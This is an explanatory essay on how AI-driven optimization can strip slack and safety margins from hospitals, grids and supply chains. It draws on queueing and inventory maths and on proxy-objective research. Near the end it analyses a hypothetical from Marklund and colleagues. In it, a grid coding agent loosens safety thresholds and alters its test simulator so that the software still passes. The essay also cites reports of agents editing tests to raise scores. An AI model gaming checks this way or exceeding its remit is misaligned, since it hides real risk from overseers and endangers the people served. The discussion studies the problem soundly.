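# How AI-driven efficiency can erode slack and safety margins in critical systems

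## What slack is, and why an efficient system tends to lose it

Critical systems carry slack, meaning resources beyond what they need under ordinary conditions. Hospitals keep some beds empty, grid operators hold some generators below full output, and warehouses store goods that nobody has ordered yet. Slack costs money all year but is needed on only a handful of days, and in some years not at all.

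AI systems now forecast demand, set stock levels and draw up rosters in many of these places, usually to lower cost or idle time. Some people worry that these systems will remove the surplus because it looks idle, and that nobody will miss it until a shock comes. They often fail to separate the claim that losing slack causes harm from the claim that AI causes organizations to lose it. Either can be true without the other. A health ministry can close beds without using AI, and a good forecast can help an organization cut stock that served no purpose.

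### The forms of slack

A buffer is stock, time or money kept between two steps so that a problem in one does not disrupt the next. Suppose a warehouse expects to sell 100 boxes of infant formula before the next delivery and keeps 130. The extra 30 are safety stock, which is inventory held in case demand exceeds the forecast.

Spare capacity means beds, staff, generators or machines that are available but not in use. Grid operators keep some as operating reserve, which is generating capacity that can replace a failed power plant or line but isn't needed on most days. A hospital ward with 30 beds and 25 patients has five spare beds, and its utilization, the share of capacity in use, is 83 percent. A hand-squeezed breathing bag kept by the bed in case the ventilator fails gives the ward redundancy, a second way of doing the same job.

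The safety margin is the distance between where people run a system and the point at which it fails. Slack helps create that distance but does not measure it. If a hospital ward has five empty beds but only enough nurses to staff two of them, it can safely take only two more patients, so its margin is two.

### Slack and waste

Slack, unlike waste, has a purpose, but that purpose is rarely visible. On a quiet day, an empty hospital bed looks the same whether it is slack or waste.

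In *To Pull or Not to Pull*, an operations research paper on factory management, Hopp and Spearman (2004) distinguish surplus by its cause. Some comes from bad practice, such as needless operations, overlong machine setups and rework. The rest exists because deliveries come late, machines break, demand jumps and people fall ill. They argue that all such variability is buffered by inventory, capacity or time. A manager can choose the mix of buffers but cannot eliminate them all. If a firm cuts its stock without adding another buffer, customers wait, and if they wait too long they cancel and the machines stand idle. So a cut that a firm books as a saving may only have shifted the buffer to its customers, who now wait longer.

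Stock can also be slack and waste at once, which any defense of buffers has to account for. Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013) describes a General Motors engine plant in the mid-1990s that piled up parts in many places so that its machining line would never stop. The piles often held defective parts, which caused more problems down the line, and the plant was half as productive as the Toyota plant it compared itself with.

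### From Cyert and March to Rasmussen

Economists first described slack as a feature of organizations. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of people with competing interests, and defined organizational slack as the difference between the firm's resources and the payments needed to hold the coalition together. Suzuki, who studies how slack affects innovation, considers this perhaps the most neutral definition available. It does not mention emergencies, but the sociologist Friedberg's reading of slack, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, shows its protective role. The main example is the unofficial stockpile that builds up in a corner of a factory and keeps the line running through small supply failures. Such reserves are unplanned, and no document states their purpose. They are also partly hidden, because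 people keep them to gain some freedom from their managers.

Toyota replaced surplus stock with spare capacity, although imitators of its lean production system believed the system was meant to eliminate surplus of this sort. Taiichi Ohno began building the system in the 1940s around just-in-time supply, in which each step receives only the parts it needs, when it needs them. Gemba Academy lists inventory among Ohno's seven wastes, and Athenarium's *Enduring lessons in business, production, and management from Taiichi Ohno* quotes his view that no waste is "more terrible than overproduction", since surplus goods require more storage, handling and managers. Car plants of the time generally worked three shifts a day, but according to Hopp and Spearman, Toyota ran two ten-hour shifts, each followed by a two-hour maintenance period that could be used to catch up if the shift had fallen short.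 In its handbook of the period, Toyota (1973) listed exposing surplus capacity as one aim of just-in-time, but also noted that idle workers, whose wages it paid regardless, could use the time to practise machine setups.

The imitators mostly copied the low stock levels. Friedberg recalls that managers learned to cut slack as "organizational fat", which worked well at first because a lot of fat had built up, but caused growing friction once they started cutting useful slack. The risk of running with little slack was known. John Krafcik, the MIT researcher who coined "lean" in 1988, contrasted it with "buffered" production and wrote that lean plants ran higher risks for greater potential gains. According to Lean Blog, Krafcik cited earlier work that had used "fragile" and "robust" for the same contrast.

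The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why a system without slack fails differently in his Normal Accident Theory, which he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory concerns two properties of systems. Complexity means that parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly reaches the others. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, lists the marks of tight coupling: delays are impossible, there is only one way to reach the goal, and supplies, equipment and personnel have little slack. According to the same list, buffers and substitutes are "fortuitously available" in loosely coupled systems, but in tightly coupled ones they exist only if a designer put them there. An AI planner that removes everything without a stated purpose saves money, but it also leaves a system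 that could once improvise with only the protections that someone listed.

Perrow's chart of industries classes power grids as tightly coupled and most manufacturing as loosely coupled. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, classes hospitals as tightly coupled, but no other health care organizations. Manufacturing may have become more tightly coupled since Perrow's chart. *Lean Production in an International Supply Chain* describes lean production as a "tightly coupled, flexible system".

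More backup is not always safer, because redundancy adds parts, and parts interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. They have more confidence in loosening the links between parts, as in air traffic control, where ample space between aircraft, a very simple kind of slack, gives a controller time to correct a mistake.

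Perrow's theory explains little about why a safe system would become less safe over time. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, supplied a mechanism in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured daily work as a point wandering inside a space with three edges. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first edge, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Management pushes the point away from bankruptcy, and staff push it away from overwork by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both pushes move the point toward the edge of safe performance, and small everyday variations in the work can then carry it over.

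Layers of protection help to conceal this drift and do not stop it. When someone breaches one of several defences, nothing happens, so they see no reason to stop. Rasmussen's main case is the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people in the shipping business had handled passenger numbers, truck loads, schedules and docking routines. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how the others' choices had affected the ship's stability.

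Rasmussen drew his account of this drift from court reports on accidents including Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. That method has a known weakness, which *Accidents, Normal* describes in another context. Investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident do not check the plants that had both and never failed. A later simulation study, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift from Rasmussen's assumptions, so the mechanism is at least coherent, but a simulation cannot establish how often or how far real organizations drift this way. The novelist Vernor Vinge took the idea to its limit in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), where civilizations optimize until nothing remains for emergencies and small disturbances bring them down.

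### Three kinds of AI optimizer

An optimizer is a person, program or AI system that chooses actions to raise or lower some quantity, its objective, as far as possible. A constraint is a limit the optimizer may not cross, even if crossing it would improve the objective. "AI" covers several quite different optimizers, which remove slack in different ways.

The most established arrangement is a forecast that feeds a planning program. A statistical model predicts next week's sales, admissions or electricity demand, and the planning program searches for the cheapest set of orders, shifts or generators that will meet the prediction. Slack here is a written number or rule, such as 30 extra boxes or a reserve as large as the biggest power plant, so an auditor can find and question it. But if the program sizes the safety stock from recent forecast errors, the stock shrinks as the forecast improves,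 without anyone deciding to cut it.

Reinforcement learning works without such a written rule. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns a policy, which determines what it does in each situation. Unless the designers add reserves as a constraint, no part of the policy specifies them. Whether the policy leaves anything spare depends on which shocks occurred in training and how much weight they had in the reward. A policy trained on data from ten calm years will run the system close to its limits.

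An LLM agent is a large language model that takes a series of actions, such as placing orders, instead of only answering questions. People instruct it in ordinary language, and it can read the memo that explains why the third pump exists. It may therefore keep a resource that nobody listed as a constraint, but it may also sell that resource after a prompt about cutting costs. Because the outcome can depend on wording, there is no single formula to inspect.

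### The argument in four steps

1. Better prediction makes a buffer look unnecessary. Safety stock covers forecast errors, so smaller errors justify less of it, and up to a point that reasoning is sound. It fails if the buffer was also covering a tail event, a rare event of extreme size that is often missing from the data behind the forecast.
2. The saving is visible and the protection is not. A closed ward improves this year's accounts. The patients it would have taken in an epidemic appear in no accounts at all.
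3. Competitors copy the cut, because a firm that keeps stock its rivals have dropped carries a cost they do not.
4. A shock then hits many thin systems at once. Each had counted on borrowing from its neighbours, but the neighbours have cut as well, and one failure sets off others in connected parts. Engineers call this a cascade.

Only the first step needs AI. Accountants and consultants have managed the middle two for decades, and *Accidents, Normal* attributes the pressure to run risky plants "hotter, faster, bigger" to competition and deregulation. In *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure*, Alderson (2024) credits operations research, a much older discipline, with the "optimized world", and places "no waste, no slack" opposite "brittle, fragile". This line from a lecture slide states the connection without demonstrating it, and it groups waste with slack,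 the two things that most need separating. If AI changes how slack is lost, it is probably through speed and uniformity. A program can revise thousands of stock levels overnight, and firms that buy the same forecasting system may cut the same buffers in the same month.

### The case for information over idle stock

Defenders of lean operation argue that information and fast response can replace idle resources, and often work better. Large stocks conceal faults, as they did at the General Motors plant, while a line with little stock exposes a fault quickly enough for someone to fix the cause. Krafcik thought that experienced workers, responsive suppliers and good product designs could neutralize many of the added risks. Toyota's history gives the claim some support. Hopp and Spearman report that as Toyota's processes became more regular, the company cut even the spare capacity between shifts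 and ran its plants close to full capacity, with stock still low.

Rasmussen's work can also support this side of the argument. People adapt to a wider margin and use it up, much as drivers may respond to better brakes by driving less carefully. Rasmussen therefore preferred to make the limit visible and let people learn to work near it, reasoning that this may be safer than requiring a wide margin that shrinks unnoticed. A good AI monitoring system might make the limit visible in this way.

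Responding to a disruption still takes spare people or goods. An early warning of a nurse shortage helps only if there is a nurse at home to call, and rerouting an order helps only if another supplier has the goods. Krafcik's experienced workforce is partly a reserve of this kind. So are the problem solvers Toyota keeps near the line to help operators in difficulty, whom Hopp and Spearman count as an even larger capacity buffer than the hours between shifts. The record of lean production is therefore better evidence that one form of slack can replace another than that a system can do without slack. Friedberg makes a similar point about French public hospitals, which experts had expected to buckle under Covid. He says they coped by mobilizing hidden resources and the surplus energy of their staff, but he offers this as an illustration and gives no figures.

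The most careful version of the lean position concedes part of this. *Just in Time, Just in Case, and Just Plain Wrong* (Womack, 2006) responds to a newspaper article that blamed just-in-time for leaving the United States exposed to pandemic flu. Womack, who led the MIT programme in which Krafcik worked, argues that a lean system can handle normal swings in demand with small, carefully calculated stocks. For true emergencies, he says, governments should buy and hold separate reserves, partly paid for by the savings from lean operation. He writes that companies could not hold such reserves on their own because they "would go bankrupt if they tried", so an opponent of the argument here accepts its third step. His scheme works only if a government buys the reserve in a quiet year. His example was ventilators. By the newspaper's count, the government then had 4,500 in store and might need tens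 of thousands more.

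## Calculating what a buffer is worth

Operations researchers can calculate how much slack a single system needs, using queueing theory for spare capacity and the newsvendor rule for safety stock. A planner who follows either method will cut slack when an AI system makes demand more predictable. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how accurate the estimates of variability and demand are.

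### Spare capacity and waiting time

Consider a single server, such as a repair crew or a hospital scanner, that takes jobs one at a time in order of arrival. In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for how long the average job waits before work on it starts. Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a set of lecture slides, splits the wait into three factors:

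average wait ≈ average service time × u/(1 − u) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2

Here u is utilization, cₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and cₛ is the same ratio for service times. The last factor measures variability. It is 0 if jobs arrive at equal intervals and all take equally long, and 1 in the standard textbook case of random arrivals and random service times.

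With variability at 1, the average wait is 4 service times at 80 percent utilization, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. If a scan takes an hour, raising utilization from 80 to 95 percent produces 19 percent more scans but lengthens the average wait from 4 hours to 19 hours.

The slides also derive the formula for jobs that arrive at random. A new arrival first waits for the server to finish any job in progress, which takes R on average. It then waits for the jobs already in line. If the average wait is W, those jobs amount to u × W of work. So W = R + uW, which gives W = R/(1 − u). R also grows with u, because a busier server is more likely to have a job in progress. The denominator, 1 − u, is the fraction of time the server is free, which is the only time it has to clear a backlog. Ten extra jobs take about 50 service times to clear at 80 percent utilization, and about 200 at 95 percent.

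Kingman (1962), in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, proved that under certain conditions, waiting times in a system close to full utilization follow an exponential distribution. About one job in 20 then waits more than three times the average.

The formula for the average wait describes a single server. It is exact at any utilization if jobs arrive at random, and otherwise it is an approximation that becomes exact as utilization nears 100 percent. Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling*, proved the first simple bounds of the same form for many servers, a problem that had been open for more than fifty years. Pooling servers shortens waits considerably. When ten servers share one line, the average wait is only 0.2 service times at 80 percent utilization and 1.7 at 95 percent. A large hospital can therefore run fuller than a small one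 for the same wait, but its waits rise more steeply as it fills. Between 80 and 95 percent, the average wait grows about eightfold with ten servers, compared with less than fivefold with one.

### What happens to a gain in predictability

Suppose an AI scheduling system halves the variability factor at a clinic with one scanner. Managers can keep the workload the same and have shorter waits, or they can book more patients until waits are as long as before.

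| Situation | Utilization | Variability | Average wait, in service times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| AI scheduling, same workload | 80% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Managers book more patients | 89% | 0.5 | 4 |
| Old variability returns | 89% | 1 | 8 |

In the third row, the clinic treats 11 percent more patients and nobody waits longer than before. But the wait doubles if the scheduling system fails or patients start to behave in ways it did not learn.

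The clinic has also lost some of its safety margin, even if the AI system keeps working perfectly. At 80 percent utilization, demand could grow by 25 percent before the queue started growing without limit, but at 89 percent it can grow by only 12.5 percent. A lasting 10 percent rise in demand would have lengthened the old average wait from 4 to about 7 service times. The same rise would lengthen the new wait to 22 service times, or to 44 if the old variability returned. These are long-run averages, and a busy afternoon would end before the line got nearly that long.

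AI can also make work less predictable. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models staff who check AI drafts and must repair the errors that slip through. In its main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation, and an average of 0.85 hours with AI. Most AI-assisted tasks take half an hour, but 15 percent come back for long repairs. If staff working by hand would be busy less than about 76 percent of the time, AI lengthens the average wait even though it shortens the average task. Above that level, the time saved outweighs the extra variability, and the wait gets shorter. In this model, AI therefore helps most where there is least slack, which supports the case for replacing idle capacity with better tools.

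In the same model, reviewers with a long queue have good reason to check fewer drafts, since every minute of checking delays their other work. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, the error risk at which a reviewer starts to check a draft rose from about 11 percent to 33 percent. Reviewers therefore run out of spare time when the drafts are at their worst. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real workplace.

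### The newsvendor rule

The rule takes its name from a street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller should keep adding papers as long as the expected gain from selling the next one exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. University of Athens' *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* derive the stopping point. The seller should stock enough that the chance of meeting all demand equals

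cost of one unit short / (cost of one unit short + cost of one unit left over)

In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and marks down the leftovers to $40 in January. Running one short costs $25 in lost profit and having one left over costs $15, so the shop should aim for a 62.5 percent chance of meeting demand. There is a 45 percent chance that it will need six or fewer and a 75 percent chance that it will need seven or fewer, so it should order seven.

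If demand follows a bell curve, the right stock is mean demand plus z standard deviations, a formula that Bilkent University's *Mini Homework 3 Comments* (2020) gives for a similar problem. The cost ratio alone determines z. According to ASCM's *Safety Stock*, a guide from a supply chain association, a firm that sets its stock from a forecast should use the standard deviation of the forecast's errors instead of the standard deviation of past demand. If AI improves the forecast, the firm will therefore hold less stock.

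### One buffer with two purposes

A hospital pharmacy expects to need 100 boxes of a drug each week, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 boxes. It stocks 140 boxes, two standard deviations above expected demand. If the errors follow a bell curve, demand exceeds this stock in 2.3 percent of weeks. Under the newsvendor rule, 140 boxes is the right amount to stock if a missing box costs about 43 times as much as a leftover one.

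The pharmacy then buys an AI forecast that halves the error to 10. The same rule now recommends 120 boxes, and the calculated risk of running out is still 2.3 percent.

If an outbreak that no forecast included raises demand by 30 boxes in an otherwise average week, the old stock would leave 10 boxes on the shelf, while the new stock would fall 10 short. With ordinary forecast errors included, the old arrangement would run out in 31 percent of such weeks and the new one in 84 percent.

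The 40 spare boxes had covered both everyday forecast errors and outbreaks, but the formula includes only forecast errors. Real stock often has several uses. AllAboutLean's *Kingman Formula*, a guide for lean manufacturers, says that inventory usually serves to buffer fluctuations but has other purposes too.

The pharmacy caused the shortage by cutting its stock to save money, not by using the better forecast. If it had used the forecast and still kept 140 boxes, it would have run out in only 16 percent of outbreak weeks, about half the old figure.

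That saving may have been right. At the costs above, the 20 boxes are worth keeping only if more than about one week in 27 is an outbreak week. But if a missing box does ten times as much harm in an outbreak, because neighbouring hospitals have none to lend, one outbreak week in five years is enough to justify them. The decision depends on how often a rare event happens and how much damage it does, and the pharmacy has poor data on both.

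### Tail events and missing data

Ten years of records have a 90 percent chance of containing no once-a-century shock. A planner can make up for the missing data by assuming a shape for the distribution. Saylor Academy's safety stock formula uses the usual assumption, that demand is independent from one period to the next and follows a bell curve.

A manager can't easily check that assumption by testing the formula against ordinary stock-outs, because a distribution with heavier tails can predict almost the same number of them. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice for heavier-tailed data, can have the same standard deviation as a bell curve and almost the same chance of exceeding the mean by two standard deviations (2.0 percent against 2.3). But a shortage at three standard deviations is five times as likely as under the bell curve, and the odds at five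 are about 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 3.5 million.

Queues have the same weakness when a few jobs are enormous. Kingman's exponential law then describes waits only up to a certain length, and the likelihood of very long waits depends on the size of the largest jobs. *On the transition from heavy traffic to heavy tails* (2010) works out the wait length at which this change occurs. Bartolucci and Vivo call the variability of AI-assisted work the hardest quantity in their model to estimate, because rare cases largely determine it.

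Sales records also omit unmet demand. As *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) points out, sales equal demand only while stock lasts. A shop that sells out of 120 boxes records 120 sales, whether customers wanted 121 boxes or 200. Cutting stock can therefore make it harder to tell from sales records whether the cut was a mistake.

One partial remedy is to train models that take account of how much stock was available on each past occasion. In *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand*, van der Haar, Willems and colleagues (2026) do this and report better results on real retail data. But if a shelf has never held more than 120 boxes, its sales records cannot show how far demand went beyond 120, so someone has to assume a figure.

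### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates are right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analyzed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three staffing plans would cost the same, and an analyst's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $10,000. The plan that looks cheapest will on average cost $8,500 more than its estimate. With ten plans the average gap is $15,400, and with a thousand it is about $32,000.

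*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimated value is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate. The best option's estimate is right on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option that looks best then tends to be the best, but it shrinks less than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published.

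An AI planner can compare far more plans than a human team could, so its cost estimate for the plan it picks may be further off. Some of the error will concern safety. A search for the lowest cost favors efficient plans, but it also favors plans that look cheap because the analysis missed the reason for a spare nurse.

A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse lies in the inflated estimate of value, and that the decision itself may still be the best available. But the inflated estimate can itself do harm if managers use it to decide how much reserve to give up.

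Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what one would have expected before the analysis, which moves the least reliable estimates furthest toward that expectation. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior probabilities would come from. The method also does little to correct an error shared by all the estimates. If every plan's estimate leaves out the same outbreak, comparing the plans will not reveal the omission.

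### Planning for error, and its limits

Operations researchers know about these problems, and they have developed several ways to make an optimizer allow for them.

A chance constraint requires a plan to work with at least a stated probability. The pharmacy's rule of two standard deviations amounts to a chance constraint at 97.7 percent. Such a rule does not distinguish a shortage of one box from a shortage of a thousand. Tail-risk measures take the size of the shortage into account. The best known, conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, so limiting it favors holding stock for very bad weeks. Estimating it requires data on those weeks, but five years of weekly records include only two or three weeks in the worst 1 percent.

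Robust optimization does not require probabilities. The planner gives a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program searches for the best plan that works everywhere within those ranges. Bertsimas (2011) argues that this may be the only reasonable approach when information about the probability distribution is not readily available.

Protecting against every worst case at once is expensive. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, presents a method that lets planners choose how many quantities may reach their worst values together. Suppose a depot supplies 100 clinics, each of which needs between 80 and 120 boxes a week. Full protection takes 12,000 boxes. But if the clinics' needs vary independently and are as likely to be above 100 as below it, the method shows that about 10,500 boxes keep the risk of a shortage to roughly 1 percent at most. The depot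 can then cut its reserve above average need by three quarters, from 2,000 boxes to about 500. An epidemic that pushes every clinic to its upper limit would break the assumption of independence and leave the depot about 1,500 boxes short.

Planners can apply the same idea to an AI forecast. *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (2025) trains a model to predict whether demand will be low (1 unit) or high (10 units), then chooses a stock level that can withstand errors in the predicted probabilities. This guards against an overconfident forecast, but not against a demand of 30, which was not one of the scenarios.

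Ben-Haim prefers to ask how wrong an estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. With 140 boxes, the pharmacy can meet demand up to 40 boxes above the forecast. With 120, it can meet only 20 above, so the cut halved the safety margin in boxes. But if the planner divides each margin by the forecast's error, the result is exactly two for both stocks, which again hides the loss.

Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, use a program to search for the worst-case disruption. They illustrate the method with the Soviet rail network of about 1955, which could carry 163,000 tons from one end to the other. One model routes the freight, another finds the track sections whose loss would reduce the flow most, and a third selects the best defences within a limited budget. This can reveal the value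 of a line that looks idle, because freight may need to use it when other lines are lost. But analysts must first list the events that could disrupt the network, and the measure of resilience applies only to those events. A shock missing from the list has no weight in the calculation, so the optimizer may remove the slack that would have absorbed it.

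## Why an optimizer uses up whatever its objective leaves out

A designer can easily leave a goal out of an objective. Hospital managers want short waits, rested nurses and spare capacity for an epidemic, but the program that plans their admissions may count only the patients treated. Researchers call this kind of partial objective a proxy objective. A program that maximizes a proxy has no reason to preserve what the proxy leaves out, and can often score higher by using it up.

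### A hospital with one shared limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides the standard model of this problem. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, such as patients treated, spare beds and staff rest, and more of any attribute is better. A shared constraint limits them all, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. A person gives an AI system an objective that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out the others. The system then maximizes that objective.

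Their first theorem is that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute the objective omits has fallen to its minimum. To prove this, suppose the system had settled while some spare beds remained. Giving up a few of them would free floor space and nursing time, which the system could use to treat slightly more patients. Its score would rise, so the state was not final. The same argument applies to any omitted attribute, whatever its purpose.

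Suppose a hospital has throughput T and spare beds S, measured in units that make one of each equally valuable, so its true value is T + S. Its staff and space limit it to combinations where T² + S² is at most 100.

| Throughput T | Spare beds S | True value T + S |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The hospital does best with about 7.1 units each of throughput (T) and spare beds. If a program then maximizes T alone, throughput rises by 41 percent, the spare beds disappear and true value falls by 29 percent. Most of that loss comes as T approaches 10. Raising T from 7.1 to 9 lowers true value by only about 5 percent, but raising it from 9.95 to 10 adds half a percent to throughput and uses up the last full unit of spare beds.

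If a hospital starts with too much slack, at T = 5, the program first raises its true value from 13.7 to 14.1, then lowers it to 10. Throughput rises the whole time, so a manager who watches only throughput cannot tell when the program has passed the best point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an example where a website has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes the objective included.

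### How large the loss can get

Spare beds cannot fall below zero, so this hospital loses at most 4.1 from its best position. The second theorem gives the conditions under which a loss can be arbitrarily large.

One condition is that, for any level of true value, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The other condition is that the lowest possible value, or floor, of at least one unmentioned attribute is low enough. Then, for any level of true value, however bad, a low enough floor guarantees that the optimization ends below that level. This holds for every starting state and every optimization method that keeps raising the score toward its maximum.

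Some forms of slack, such as spare beds, soon reach a limit beyond which they can't be cut, but a backlog of postponed maintenance can grow for years before anything forces a repair.

The condition on trade-offs holds, for example, if each further unit of an attribute is worth steadily less relative to the resources it uses. Spare capacity behaves this way under Kingman's formula for waiting times. If attributes trade at a fixed rate, there may be no loss. With a limit of T + S ≤ 14 and a true value of T + S, every allocation that uses all the resources is worth 14, so the hospital can fill its spare beds without losing any value.

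Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the outcome of the first theorem "may not even be suboptimal". If the limit were T + S ≤ 10 and a unit of throughput were worth two spare beds, the best plan would have no spare beds, and a program that ignored spare beds would find that plan. Similarly, a program whose objective left out the piles of defective parts at the General Motors engine plant would have cleared them away, and the plant would have been better for it. The theorem therefore predicts that surplus the objective leaves out will disappear, whether it is slack or waste.

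### Constraints, supervisors and uncertainty

The AI researcher Stuart Russell had made the point informally some years earlier in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), where he wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Real planning programs do have constraints, which change the result.

If the hospital requires S to be at least 2, the program stops at T = 9.8 and S = 2, for a true value of 11.8 instead of 10. The constraint helps, but the program keeps no more reserve than the required minimum. It also doesn't protect attributes that have no minimum of their own. If staff rest, R, is added as a third attribute under the same limit, a balanced hospital has 5.8 of each, for a true value of 17.3. The program still stops at T = 9.8 and S = 2, with R at zero.

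Some slack survives even when no rule protects it, because of physical limits or limits on what the optimizer controls. The first theorem assumes that an optimizer can convert every attribute its objective leaves out into one it includes, but a hospital cannot put a hip patient in an incubator, and a program that controls only the roster cannot sell the backup generator. How much slack an AI system can remove therefore depends on how much it controls.

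Supervisors can also revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that people do this all the time in practice, and propose periodic revision as one remedy. This remedy depends on someone measuring what the objective omits.

The forum essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's remark on other grounds, arguing that an optimizer is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This is a good reply when the slack serves the objective. A planner that is unsure how many patients will arrive tomorrow has reason to keep some beds free, because a full ward would block more profitable or urgent cases and lower its score. But if the objective counts only the hospital's own patients, uncertainty gives the planner no such reason to keep a bed free for a neighbouring hospital's emergencies.

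*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that the remark may fail when variables only need to take plausible values, but argues that holding a quantity steady is also extreme optimization, because it pushes the quantity's variance as low as possible. A program told to keep waits at exactly four hours might call in off-duty nurses to smooth out every small fluctuation, leaving none to call in an emergency.

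### Mentioning slack is not enough

Adding spare beds to the objective may not be enough to fix it. The philosopher Neth criticized the 2021 model for considering only objectives that omit something entirely, when a simplified objective could mention every attribute and still be wrong. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives familiar examples of measures that stand in for something larger, such as step counts for health and test scores for education.

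Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective that rises with every attribute but weighs them wrongly can lead to any outcome where no attribute can rise without another falling. The damage can therefore be as bad as the worst of these outcomes, but no worse. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that reward both would still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

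In the hospital example, a rough estimate of what slack is worth can prevent most of the harm, but a very small weight prevents little. If the objective gives spare beds half their true weight, the program chooses T = 8.9 and S = 4.5, and true value falls only 5 percent below the best. If it gives them a tenth of their true weight, the program keeps just one unit of spare beds, and true value falls 23 percent below the best.

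Cross and colleagues also show how one error can decide the outcome. In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. Of the four possible settings, one makes two trains crash. The system values the other three exactly as people do, but it ranks the crash highest and so chooses it. A test that sampled settings at random would find agreement three times out of four. As with the optimizer's curse, searching for the best option selects the one the system overvalues. The proofs show only that such objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues say they cannot tell how likely training is to produce one.

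### Why more capable systems may do more damage

In the hospital model, the harm comes from pushing a known trade-off too far. A more capable system can also find trade-offs nobody had considered. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies a very large amount of information about what people want.

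They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The upper baseline is the best result a system can get while knowing nothing about the world or its designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result when a highly capable system pursues an arbitrary objective and rearranges the world to suit it. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold somewhere between the two.

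The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps the service its engineers already provide. If it makes random changes, they would probably cause a few minor disruptions at worst, because reviewers would reject almost all of them.

Now suppose the utility scores a very capable agent on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so the outage count falls, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. Both scores look good, but the agent has used up the safety margin that the small outages were protecting, and the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

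The example is hypothetical, although Marklund and colleagues compare it to reports of coding agents that changed software tests to get better benchmark scores. A utility could forbid changes to the simulator, and Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually rule out any single failure after spotting it. But they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

Their first theorem puts a number on the difficulty:

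information needed, in bits ≥ D / p

Here D grows with the information needed to specify one safe outcome, and p is the probability that a capable system can bring about a particular outcome on demand, calculated for the most attainable outcome. A small p raises the requirement because the first safe outcome on the designer's list may be impossible, so the list needs many alternatives. For the grid agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

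The bound depends heavily on those estimates and can also be modest. In the simplest version of the model, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the system must reach a safe one half the time, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. The true requirement could be higher, since this is only a lower bound, but the theorem makes a safe objective impractical only if safe outcomes are also extraordinarily rare or hard to attain.

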